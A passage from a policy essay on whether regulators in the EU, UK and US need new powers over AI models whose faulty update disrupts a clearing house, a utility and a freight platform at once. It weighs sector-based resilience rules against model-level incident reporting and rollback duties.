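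In the EU, the body best placed to see the whole incident is EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber-crisis authorities that coordinates the response to large cyber incidents across sectors. But it depends on national authorities recognising that three seemingly unrelated problems are connected, and it cannot give orders to the developer. In the United States, the clearing house would report to the SEC, the electricity company might report to NERC and the Department of Energy, and the freight platform might again report to nobody.

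### Do regulators need new powers?

British MPs have made one of the broadest cases for new powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the rules for AI, including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. All three gaps arise in the test case. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a clause the government tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

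Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has defended the existing approach, in which each sector's regulator oversees AI in its own field. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he rejected mandatory outside testing before release and warned that further rules could make it harder to use the most advanced systems, which American companies build. That would be a real disadvantage for a country that depends on imports. A developer that faces a demand for inspection could release its model there six months late, leaving a utility or a bank with an older and possibly less reliable one in the meantime.

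Relying on resilience rules also has a practical advantage, because regulators don't have to predict how an AI model will fail. A clearing member that can pay its margin by hand can keep paying it through a bad update, a cloud outage or a burst pipe in the server room. The first annual report on incidents under DORA supports this broad approach. It found that suppliers caused a third of the technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), so rules that concentrated on AI developers would do little about the other two-thirds.

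Resilience rules work well for a fault inside one firm, and regulators would gain more by enforcing them than by writing AI versions of the same duties. They work less well for the update of 3 December, because a supervisor could find each member's plans adequate and still not know that twelve members depend on the same model. The rules also don't address agents that work correctly but sell at the same time, because no firm has had an incident to report.

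To close those gaps, regulators need information before they need a general power to switch AI off. If incident reports had to name the model and version behind an affected agent, and authorities in different sectors compared reports the same day, an official could connect the late margin payments with the power cut after two reports instead of a month of investigation. The developer would also need a duty to tell its customers promptly about a fault and to restore the previous version if asked. Authorities would still lack information from the freight platform until a law required it to report too.
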